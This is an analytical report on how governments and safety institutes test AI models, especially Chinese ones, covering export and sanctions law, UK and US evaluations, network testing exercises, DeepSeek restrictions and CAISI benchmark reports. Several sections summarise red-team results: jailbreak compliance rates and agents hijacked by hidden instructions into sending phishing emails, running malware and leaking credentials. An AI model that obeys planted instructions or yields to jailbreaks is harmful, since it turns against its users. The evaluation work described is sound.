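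In October 2025 China went further and punished TechInsights, a Canadian firm, for work done mostly outside China. The firm buys electronic products, takes their chips apart and sells reports on how the chips were made. In 2023 it showed that a new Huawei phone contained an advanced Chinese-made processor, which embarrassed the American officials whose export controls were meant to keep China from making such chips. At the start of October 2025, Bloomberg reported TechInsights' finding that Huawei's best AI chips still contained parts from Taiwan and South Korea, which was awkward for Huawei.

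On 9 October China's commerce ministry put TechInsights and several of its subsidiaries on its "unreliable entity list". The ministry barred them from trading with or investing in China and told people and companies there not to deal with them or send them data. It accused the firms it listed that day of hostile acts such as helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies. Most of the others were defence and anti-drone businesses. China announced new export controls on the same day, three weeks before Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in South Korea, so the listing may have had as much to do with bargaining as with any single report.

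Like an AI institute that downloads a Chinese model, TechInsights could investigate Huawei's chips without the company's permission. China could not take back the chips TechInsights had already bought, just as Z.ai cannot recall its weights. China could only make the firm's next investigation harder and frighten its Chinese contacts.

### Downloading a model from a listed company

The United States added Z.ai, under its earlier name Zhipu, to the Entity List in January 2025. American companies have kept using Chinese open-weight models, and the House Homeland Security Committee has asked companies including Airbnb and DoorDash about their use. Anyone testing a Z.ai model has to work out which dealings the listing restricts.

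Downloading the weights is the easiest case. The Entity List licence requirement, in section 744.11 of the Export Administration Regulations, applies when someone sends an item covered by the regulations to the listed company, or lets the company take part in the transaction as a buyer, recipient or user. A download moves software from the company to the user. Section 734.7 also places most software outside the regulations once anyone can obtain it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reported that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. That licence lets people copy and pass on the model freely.

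The regulations define publication for software in general, but the Commerce Department has applied the idea to AI models. Its January 2025 rule on exports of advanced models exempted published weights. The department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, for reasons unrelated to the exemption. The exemption is therefore good evidence of how officials thought, but it does not bind them now.

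The House committee found that some Chinese developers' licences now require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. It is unsettled whether a model with such terms still counts as published. This probably doesn't matter for a tester who only downloads the model, because the software isn't going to the listed company.

### Paying for the service

GLM-5.2 has about 744 billion parameters, so running it requires a cluster of expensive processors or at least a very powerful workstation. Z.ai also sells access to its own copy, charging $1.40 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent and $4.40 per million received. A small laboratory would naturally choose the paid service.

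The Entity List does not forbid the payment itself, because money is not an item under the export regulations. Z.ai's addition to the Entity List in January 2025 did not put it on the Treasury's separate list of people and companies whom Americans may not pay.

The greater legal risk comes from the content of the test. The rules don't cover a question about the weather, but a hacking test may include unpublished attack code, a custom testing tool or a description of a secret flaw. Sending such material from America to Z.ai's computers could count as exporting software or technology to a listed company. Exports to Z.ai require a licence for everything the regulations cover, including ordinary items that need no licence for most destinations. Testers can avoid the problem by using only published questions, but a model may have seen those during training. If they run the downloaded weights on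 their own machines, they can use unpublished questions without sending them to Z.ai.

Z.ai says it trained the GLM-5 family on roughly 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B processors. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using these chips anywhere in the world could break American rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made them with American technology and without a licence. The department said it would not pursue anyone who obtained a chip only to analyse what it could do. This protects the kind of work TechInsights does. But the department did not say whether a customer "uses" a chip by sending questions to a model that runs on it, and many customers would have no way of knowing which chips a model was running on.

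Z.ai's paid service is also a weaker basis for a public finding than the published weights, because the company could change the model between tests and nobody outside it could confirm that the model matched those weights. The Huawei centre spent years on a similar problem, trying to confirm that Huawei's binaries matched the source code it had inspected.

### Sending Z.ai the results

The safest way to share a test report with Z.ai is to publish it. Under section 734.7 of the US Export Administration Regulations, information posted on a public website is no longer subject to the regulations, even though Z.ai's engineers can read it.

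A private warning is harder to classify. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary for, among other things, developing, producing, using or repairing an item. A score of 17 steps out of 32 probably doesn't qualify, but a detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards, with advice on retraining it, might well qualify. Emailing that account from the United States to Beijing would then be an export that needed a licence, and applicants would face a presumption of refusal. The regulations protect some material shared before publication, for instance with a journal's reviewers, but they don't mention sharing it with the company under test.

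Soon after listing Huawei in 2019, the Commerce Department issued a temporary licence that, among other things, let people tell the company about security flaws in its equipment. When that licence lapsed in 2020, the department kept a narrower permanent exclusion for such reports, which suggests that they could otherwise have required permission. Z.ai's entry, as published in January 2025, had no similar exclusion.

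Cautious organizations also interpret these rules too broadly. In May 2019 the IEEE, a large engineering association based in New York, barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals because it feared breaking the rules. It lifted the ban within days of the news becoming public, after the Commerce Department clarified what was allowed.

How American export rules affect an institute depends partly on where it works. CAISI is part of the department that enforces these rules, so it could ask a colleague about them, but a private American laboratory has to guess or apply. The rules mostly don't cover findings that UK AISI writes in Britain, unless the findings include enough controlled American material. In a joint project, the two institutes would have to keep track of who wrote what.

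Export law makes it harder to detect political bias by comparing how an institute warns American and Chinese developers about flaws. If it warned American developers privately but let Z.ai learn of a flaw from a public website, it could appear to favour the Americans when it was only being cautious about the law. An official who didn't want to warn a Chinese company could also use the law as a plausible excuse.

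### What Chinese law can do to a tester

China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed in June 2021, lets the government penalise people and organisations that directly or indirectly help to make or carry out "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens or companies. The penalties in article 6 include refusing entry to China, freezing property there and banning anyone in China from doing business with the target. Article 5 allows officials to extend these penalties to a target's close family and senior managers, and under article 7 the officials' decisions are final.

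Although testing a model is not itself a restrictive measure, CAISI's ranking of GLM-5.3 as the downloadable model most capable of hacking could support a new restriction. China has already penalised researchers for supplying evidence that could support restrictions. In December 2023 it sanctioned Kharon, an American research company, and two researchers under its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. The foreign ministry said that they had gathered sensitive information on Xinjiang and provided a basis for American sanctions. The same reasoning would apply to a laboratory if a minister quoted its report when restricting Chinese AI.

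Article 12 forbids anyone to carry out, or help carry out, a foreign country's discriminatory measures, and lets a Chinese company harmed by a violation sue for damages in a Chinese court. An American tester that refused to share its results with Z.ai because of the Entity List would be obeying American law but might be breaking Chinese law. It is unsettled whether a court would treat a withheld test report as harm, or accept that the law applies to a laboratory with no presence in China. In March 2025, the State Council issued rules that added possible penalties, such as restrictions on receiving data from China.

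The danger to a tester depends on what it has in China. A government institute with no office or property there risks little beyond its employees' freedom to travel. A global consultancy that tests models for clients and also sells to Chinese companies could lose the whole Chinese market. Any firm with employees in Beijing also faces the risk that they will be detained, as happened in the Mintz case.

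## The first safety institutes and the first Chinese model, 2023 to mid-2025

The state AI institutes faced little danger of such reprisals at first, because they began by testing models from friendly countries whose developers had agreed to the tests. None of them is known to have published a test devoted to a Chinese model before CAISI's DeepSeek comparison of September 2025. Until then, governments that wanted to act against a Chinese model used privacy regulators and rules about official devices.

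### Bletchley and the access deals

In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology and was one of 28 countries that signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. According to the UK AI Safety Institute, eleven countries and the leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, also agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, but China was not part of that agreement.

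The agreement had no legal force. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that the British safety institute could get access to models only if the companies agreed, Computer Weekly reported. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) signed agreements, also voluntary, with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Some developers also kept some control over what testers published. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes one company's terms, which let outside evaluators publish independently only after the company had reviewed the text and possibly removed parts of it.

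Developers could still refuse pre-release testing years later. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

### Results under colour names

UK AISI published its first results on 20 May 2024, in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024). It had tested five models already in public use, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow.

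The capability results are now mainly of historical interest. The best models solved more than half of the hacking puzzles written for high-school students, and none completed a software task of the kind that could take a human expert over four hours. The safeguard results were unfavourable. Green complied with up to 28% of the institute's own harmful questions when testers simply asked them. When testers used basic attacks, all four models in this part of the exercise complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts. Safeguards have improved since. In a later announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government said that the time needed to find a general way past a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours, though testers could still get past every system's safeguards.

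Each developer received detailed findings on its own model, while the public got a selection of results under the colour names. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that outsiders didn't know which models these were or whether the institute had tested the latest versions. Yellow was missing from the safeguard results without explanation. By October the UK AI Security Institute was describing the exercise as a test of four models.

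The institute didn't explain why it hid the names. It may have wanted to avoid telling attackers which model to try first. It also had reasons to spare the developers. It relied on them for access, and it published the results a day before a summit in Seoul that Britain co-hosted with South Korea. Sixteen companies, including Z.ai (then called Zhipu), signed voluntary safety commitments there, and naming the weakest model that week could have embarrassed one of them.

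Some tests produced no public results. The progress report of May 2024 mentions that the institute tested an advanced model before its release, but doesn't name it. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes Anthropic as saying that the British institute tested a near-final version of that model, which came out in June 2024, and shared the results with its American counterpart. In October the British institute said it had done "several pre-deployment tests", but it had not published results from any of them. This is firm evidence that a state tested an ally's models without publishing the results, though it doesn't show whether the testers found anything embarrassing.

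### Two American models tested by two governments

In late 2024 the American and British institutes began publishing results that named the models. Their first joint report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) came out on 19 November and covered the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released on 22 October. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes published their findings on it on 18 December.

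The developers saw the findings before they released the models, but said very little about them in their own documents. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint test without giving the results, and OpenAI wrote in its report on o1 that the government evaluations were "not included in this report". Customers could learn on release day that two governments had tested the model, but had to wait two to four weeks for the results.

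In the Claude report, American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly known tricks. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, called the results on biology and safeguards "significant shortcomings". The report criticised an ally's product, but the ally had co-written it with Britain and the developer had consented to the test, so publishing it did almost no diplomatic damage.

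The o1 results show how much a model's ranking can depend on the choice of test. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 45% of the 40 public hacking challenges the Americans gave it, against 35% for the best comparison model. On the British institute's apprentice-level challenges, o1 solved 36%, against 46% for the best comparison model. If each government had published only its own results, both reports would have been accurate, but they would have given opposite impressions of whether o1 was the better hacker. The version they tested also had trouble using software tools, so a better-adjusted version might have scored higher.

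Britain withheld its biology findings both times. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that they were missing from the Claude report, and NIST wrote of o1 that UK AISI was not publishing in this domain "at this time". Neither institute gave a reason. British caution about national-security information is a likelier explanation than a wish to protect the American companies, because the American government published its own biology results on the same two models.

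The o1 report also has no section on safeguards, the subject that had produced the least flattering result a month earlier. The institutes' limited period of access before release may fully explain the omission, but the published record would look the same if someone had left the section out to avoid a second embarrassing finding.

### The Network and its exercises

The Network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, starting the day after the Claude report came out. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists its members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, with the United States as first chair. China had signed the Bletchley declaration but was not a founding member. The other governments had a practical reason as well as a political one for starting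 without China, because it had not yet presented a counterpart institute.

In their *Mission Statement*, the members said they might run joint tests and share results from domestic tests. They had completed three joint exercises by mid-2025.

| Published | Models | Languages | Use of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, from Meta | 14, in one of three tests | Model named beside its scores |
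| February 2025 | Mistral Large, from France, and Google's Gemma 2 | 10 | Models named, but scores given for "Model A" and "Model B" |
| July 2025 | Two as agents, two as judges and two in hacking tests | 9, outside the hacking tests | No models named |

The United States helped lead the first exercise, but the reports on the other two do not list it as a participant.

The first was a rehearsal, reported in Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Three institutes gave the same model the same school mathematics problems, and Singapore measured a score about five points or more below the others because the institutes' software differed in how it read answers and limited their length. Once the teams had fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. On a reading test, the American score was nearly ten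 points above the British one because the Americans had put more work into their instructions to the model.

The later exercises produced findings that could embarrass a developer. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found that Model A gave acceptable answers to 85.1% of prompts on average and Model B to 73.7%. Both models were weakest at resisting attempts to trick them, especially in languages other than English. In the third exercise, the institutes tested agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that one model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks involving fraud or leaks of private information, and the other in about 23%.

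### Technical caution or diplomacy

The Network's members gave a technical reason for concentrating on method. Seah and colleagues wrote that the results were not the main point because the science of testing agents was so new. Small choices had moved scores by several points in the pilot, which supports this reasoning. In the third exercise, each model attempted only 156 tasks once in each language, so a two-point difference could come from about three tasks. Faulty translations of the software tools caused some failures. A ranking based on these scores could have misled buyers and been unfair to a company.

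The diplomatic reading is that ten governments could more easily agree on a report with no criticism of any member's industry. France took part in the second exercise, and one of the two models tested came from Mistral, France's best-known AI company. The members also named fewer models as the results became more sensitive. They identified Llama when reporting its scores on school mathematics, but didn't say which models they had tested for willingness to help with fraud.

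The second report names both models and gives both scores but hides which score belongs to which model. Small samples and faulty tools are good reasons to print wide margins of error or to hold back the scores, but they don't explain this choice. The most natural explanation is that the members wanted to spare somebody embarrassment. That may have been a courtesy to the companies more than to their governments, since Britain had used colour names in a test it ran alone. In the third exercise, readers can't tell whether any of the models was Chinese, so it can't be used to compare how the members treat rivals and allies.

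The International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025, a change that allows the same two interpretations. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to evolving priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that Britain would coordinate the group. The new name does describe what the exercises had been about from the start. But Britain and the United States had already removed the word from the names of their own institutes that year. In February 2026, NIST (2026) said that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions, so at least one member openly treated the work on method as part of its foreign policy.

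### What the Network advises on reporting

In July 2026 the members published their first guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Under the guidance, evaluators should state the purpose of a test, report the uncertainty in the results and keep full logs of the questions and answers. They should also record the model's version, who was hosting it, whether its safeguards were on and how anyone tried to bypass them. The Network did not identify the model in its own third exercise, which an outsider would need to know to repeat the test.

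The guidance mainly concerns capability tests that a computer can mark. It excludes attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. It also sets no rule on whether to name a model or warn its developer first. However, its glossary describes preregistration as best practice. Evaluators would agree on their experiments and a draft report before they start work on the model, which would make it harder to withhold an awkward result.

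Canada's institute addressed disclosure in a companion article, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's innovation department, ISED. It recommends openness by default and "selective disclosure", which means withholding details because they are dangerous, such as working attack methods or questions about weapons, not because of whom a finding would hurt. The public would get the least detail, while trusted governments and developers could get more. The article also recommends that evaluators declare their relationship with the developer, but not that a government institute declare its state's interest in a trade dispute or an alliance with the developer's country.

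### DeepSeek R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming. Within a week DeepSeek's chat app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. The app sent users' questions to the company's servers in China, but anyone who downloaded the weights could run R1 without sending DeepSeek anything.

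By the end of January, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had tested R1 with 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection that UK AISI had also used on the models it named by colour. R1 complied with all of them, OpenAI's o1-preview with about a quarter, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with 96%, so weak safeguards were not unique to Chinese models. Governments could have repeated this test in days, but most of those that acted relied on other kinds of evidence.

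Italy's data-protection authority was the first to act. On 28 January it asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called this answer completely insufficient, and on 30 January it ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. Its evidence was the reply and DeepSeek's published privacy policy, in which the company said it kept data on servers in China.

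Taiwan's digital ministry told government bodies on 31 January not to use DeepSeek, and the premier confirmed the ban three days later. The ministry said the service was a Chinese product and could leak information across borders. These objections concerned the company's nationality and where the data went, so they would have applied equally to a perfectly safe model.

Australia gave even less detail. On 4 February the head of its Home Affairs department ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and devices. She concluded that the products posed an unacceptable security risk, citing an analysis of threats and risks that the government did not publish. The home affairs minister said the approach did not single out any country.

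South Korea's privacy commission published the most. DeepSeek admitted to the commission that it had neglected Korean law, and on 15 February it stopped new downloads of its app in the country. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent user data to companies in China and the United States without consent. The data included the text of users' questions, which went to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek had stopped sending the questions by then, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

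South Korea's intelligence service also published something close to a behaviour test. In February it said that the app collected too much personal data, including typing patterns that could identify a user. It added that the model gave different answers in different languages, naming Korea as the origin of kimchi when asked in Korean and China when asked in Chinese. South Korea depends on both the United States and China, and the theory predicts that such a country won't criticise a Chinese model alone unless the law requires it. The privacy commission's case fits that prediction fairly well, but the intelligence service's statement doesn't.

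### Acting without a safety finding

The government with the mildest measure published the most evidence, and the two that banned DeepSeek from official devices published the least. Much of this is due to the law. A privacy regulator has to show that a company broke a rule about handling personal data. Under European law, a company is expected to explain its legal basis for using the data, so an inadequate answer can be enough for the regulator to issue an emergency order without testing the model or deciding whether it is dangerous.

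Privacy law also gives a government some protection against accusations of bias, because the same rules apply to everyone. Italy, for example, had temporarily blocked ChatGPT, an American service, in 2023. A company can also often end a privacy case by changing its practices, as DeepSeek did in South Korea.

A government choosing software for its own staff needs even less proof, because it is acting as a customer and may refuse a product on suspicion. Officials can rely on secret intelligence without exposing their sources, which avoids the disclosure dilemma, and they make no measurable claim that the developer could refute.

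These privacy powers hardly affect the model itself. Microsoft began offering R1 on its own cloud service in the same week that Italy acted against DeepSeek's app. Italy's order concerned how DeepSeek handled data, so it gave Microsoft's customers no reason to avoid Microsoft's copy and no information about how easily the model would help with a crime.

China responded mildly to the restrictions on DeepSeek. On 6 February, after Taiwan, Australia and several South Korean ministries had restricted it, a foreign ministry spokesman said that Beijing had never required companies to collect or store data illegally and never would. He accused unnamed countries of stretching the idea of national security and politicising trade and technology, and promised to protect the rights of Chinese firms. When South Korea announced later that month that it had halted downloads, he said that China told its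 companies to obey local law abroad. Beijing is not known to have imposed a trade penalty on any of the four governments over DeepSeek.

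## The United States publishes on Chinese models, September 2025 to May 2026

The governments that restricted DeepSeek in early 2025 relied mostly on privacy law and unpublished risk assessments. In July 2025, the White House directed CAISI to test Chinese models and publish its findings. The centre released three such reports between September 2025 and May 2026.

### An order to publish

The order is one of more than a hundred recommendations in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released on 23 July 2025. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archived copy of the text, CAISI was to "conduct research and, as appropriate, publish evaluations" of China's most advanced models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House asked CAISI to look for security flaws and backdoors in adversaries' AI and to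 assess those systems' capabilities and adoption, but did not instruct it to publish the results. When NIST summarised the mandate two months later, it left out "as appropriate" and described a direction to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models in general.

The White House also told CAISI to test advanced models for national security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers", again without instructing it to publish the results. So the White House had decided in advance whose flaws CAISI had to make public, much as Congress did in 1983 when it required reports only on Soviet compliance.

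A standing order makes each report politically easier to publish. No minister has to make a new decision to criticise a Chinese company, and a Chinese diplomat would be objecting to a policy that is already public, so each further report probably gives less offence than the first. The government also finds it harder to explain why it hasn't published a report. In the disclosure models of Dye and his successors, both changes should lead a government to publish more, including mild results it would not otherwise have bothered to release.

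But the order had no timetable, and the phrase "as appropriate" let CAISI skip a model or wait without telling anyone. Britain's reports on Huawei came out every year, so a missing one would have been noticed. The order also wasn't law, and McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House releases ‘America’s AI Action Plan’* (2025) called the plan's contents nonbinding policy goals. But CAISI's staff answer to a member of the president's cabinet, so they had good reason to comply, and Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) lists model evaluations among the ways agencies responded.

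### DeepSeek, September 2025

CAISI published its first report under the plan on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 (an update of R1) and the newer V3.1 with four American models, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Some of the 19 benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the gap in capability was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models.

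The security results were much worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested whether agents could be hijacked, which happens when an attacker hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an incoming message, and the agent follows it instead of the user's instructions. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow such hidden instructions as agents running on GPT-5 and Opus 4. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login credentials.

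CAISI also made openly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, wording meant to get past a model's safeguards. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American reference models. On a set of politically sensitive questions, the American models repeated some inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives, and the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many.

CAISI's remaining findings were about cost and adoption. One American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as GPT-5 mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to reach similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Downloads of DeepSeek's models from model-sharing platforms had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. NIST listed adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged, but a few lines later it warned that DeepSeek's products were contributing to a rapid rise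 in the use of Chinese models.

NIST's technical staff wrote that the security and censorship problems "may pose a risk" to developers, consumers and national security. Above their findings on the same page, Howard Lutnick called the report a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". The word "adversary" came from the Action Plan, but Lutnick applied it to a company's product. He also widened the conclusion from DeepSeek to foreign AI in general, although CAISI had tested no model from France, Canada or any other third country. The results are a good reason for an office not to let R1-0528 read email from strangers, but they don't justify avoiding all foreign AI.

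The results also don't show hostile intent. Eric Hartford, who makes AI models with their refusals removed, fiercely attacked the report in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He wrote that it contained no evidence of backdoors, malicious code or data theft by DeepSeek's models, though he accepted that they are easier to jailbreak. The credentials that leaked in CAISI's simulation went to an imaginary attacker, not to DeepSeek. A later report, described in November by the Washington think tank FDD (2025), came closer to an accusation. It found that DeepSeek's programming got dramatically worse when requests contained slogans that the Communist Party considers sensitive. Somebody could have built that in, or it could be a side effect of training a model to avoid certain subjects, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

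### Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025

Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI tested it that month and published a short web report on 12 December. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American models and only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

"Modest" is fair on average, since Kimi scored about four percentage points higher than V3.1 across the eight tests. CAISI also called the improvement modest "in particular" in hacking and mathematics, but its table doesn't support this well. On CVE-Bench, a set of tasks about known software flaws, Kimi scored 50.5% against V3.1's 36.7%, the largest gain in the table. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the two models tied at 40%. In mathematics, Kimi beat Opus 4 by more than ten points on both tests and narrowly beat GPT-5 on one of them.

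Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025) reported a more favorable result from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which placed Kimi just behind GPT-5. CAISI also found Kimi close to GPT-5 in science and general knowledge, but well behind it on the longer tasks that require a model to break into a system. An index that gave those tasks less weight would rank Kimi higher, so the two assessments differ less than they seem to.

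To measure censorship, CAISI asked each model sensitive questions and calculated the average share of Communist Party talking points that its answers agreed with. Kimi agreed with about 26% when asked in Chinese, as much as R1-0528, but only 7% in English and hardly any in Spanish or Arabic. An American business that used the model only in English would therefore see little such agreement. CAISI had added questions since September and warned against comparing the scores with the earlier ones.

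The report included no results for hijacking or jailbreaks. CAISI noted that people had downloaded Kimi only a tenth as often in its first month as they had DeepSeek R1 in the same period.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026

CAISI's third report, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, came out on 1 May 2026, two weeks before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing. CAISI tested the model in April, so its officials can't have held the results back for long.

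CAISI (2026) called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and put it "about 8 months" behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. The table gives six of the nine benchmarks and the combined score.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32%, partly estimated |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
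| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| School mathematics contest (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

This report had no statement from Lutnick, and one of its three key findings favoured DeepSeek. V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the most competitive American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The theory of selective disclosure predicts that a government will be slow to publish good news about a rival's product, but CAISI put this finding near the top of the page.

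The report did not cover censorship, party narratives, hijacking or jailbreaks. Omitting the first two is odd, because they were the only subjects the Action Plan told CAISI to publish on. Somebody may have wanted to keep the most provocative subjects out of the news before the summit two weeks later. It is at least as likely that CAISI rushed out the capability scores while interest in the model was high, since the December report on Kimi also left out security and no summit was near then. CAISI had security and safeguard results for V4 by July, when it used them for comparison in its report on another Chinese model, but the public record doesn't show whether it had them in April.

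### How the combined score works

The score comes from a simple version of item response theory. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A computer finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit a large table of successes and failures. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds, which depends only on the difference in their abilities.

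On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a 200-point lead multiplies them by the square root of ten, about 3.2, which CAISI rounds to three. Opus 4.6 leads V4 by 199 points, so on a task where V4 has even odds, Opus 4.6 has odds of about 3.2 to 1, or a 76% chance. The same gap turns a 10% chance into about 26%, and a 90% chance into about 97%. GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points, which multiplies the odds by about 14 and turns an even chance into 93%.

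V4 scored 51 points higher than GPT-5.4 mini, but CAISI gave uncertainty margins of 28 points for V4 and 46 for GPT-5.4 mini, so the two ranges overlap.

The method treats ability as a single quantity, but the gap between V4 and Opus 4.6 varied by subject. V4 matched or beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and one of two science tests, and was 14 to 17 points behind on hacking, PortBench and the abstract puzzles. A school choosing a maths tutor would see a quite different gap from a bank choosing a programmer. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) makes the same objection to any single figure for how far open models trail closed ones.

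The number of months also depends on how the domains are weighted. CAISI counts its five domains equally, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only one of V4's tests that measured abstract reasoning. It therefore probably counted for as much as the three mathematics contests combined. V4 did badly on ARC-AGI-2 and well on the contests. Equal weighting is defensible, because nearly every advanced model now scores above 90% on those contests, so they no longer distinguish one model from another.

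### Private tests and other estimates of the gap

Hartford complained that CAISI relied on secret benchmarks that nobody could reproduce. CAISI keeps some questions private because a model may have seen public ones during training, which inflates its score. According to CAISI, V4 looked about two months behind the frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, and eight months behind on CAISI's own set. CAISI also said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and hadn't picked them by result. Outsiders have to take its word for that, but they could check it if CAISI published a dated list of planned tests.

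Only part of the gap depends on secret questions. PortBench is CAISI's own private test, but the ARC Prize Foundation runs the abstract puzzles, and CAISI later described its hacking challenges as public. V4 was far behind on all three. The hacking result is weaker evidence because CAISI ran V4 on only some of the challenges and estimated the rest of the score statistically.

CAISI's contrast between two months and eight also made DeepSeek look more boastful than it was. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's technical paper, in which the company concedes that V4 trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". CAISI's page doesn't include this estimate.

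Independent estimates mostly fall near CAISI's figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted online, instead compared open-weight models with closed ones. It put the lag at eight to ten months on private benchmarks and found that public benchmarks understate it by nearly half. That finding supports CAISI's case for private tests, although some of the private benchmarks in the analysis weren't entirely private.

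Another Epoch AI estimate is much lower. It has the best open-weight models an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Unlike CAISI's comparison, this one sorts models by access instead of country, but most of the leading open models are Chinese. The mix of public and private tests may account for some of the difference between the estimates. Statistical methods probably don't explain it, since the method in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is also based on item response theory.

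Observers also disagree about the trend. *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) uses CAISI's chart as evidence that the gap is widening, whereas CAISI wrote only that the American lead tends to be roughly eight months. Together, these estimates support nothing much more precise than a lag of four to ten months. CAISI's estimate of eight months is unremarkable within that range and shows no obvious sign of political inflation.

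### Which American models to compare

Hartford also accused CAISI of leaving out other open models, such as Meta's Llama and France's Mistral, which would have shown that weak safeguards are common among open models. He was partly wrong, because CAISI had included gpt-oss, an American open-weight model. CAISI reported that gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. It also reported that DeepSeek's models helped with most of the malicious requests when CAISI used a well-known jailbreak, while gpt-oss did not. Hartford called the larger version of gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak" but gave no figures.

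His wider point is better. In the Cisco test of January 2025, Llama complied with nearly as many harmful requests as R1. Had CAISI included Llama in its comparison, safe and unsafe models might have divided less neatly by country and more by whether their developers spend heavily on safeguards.

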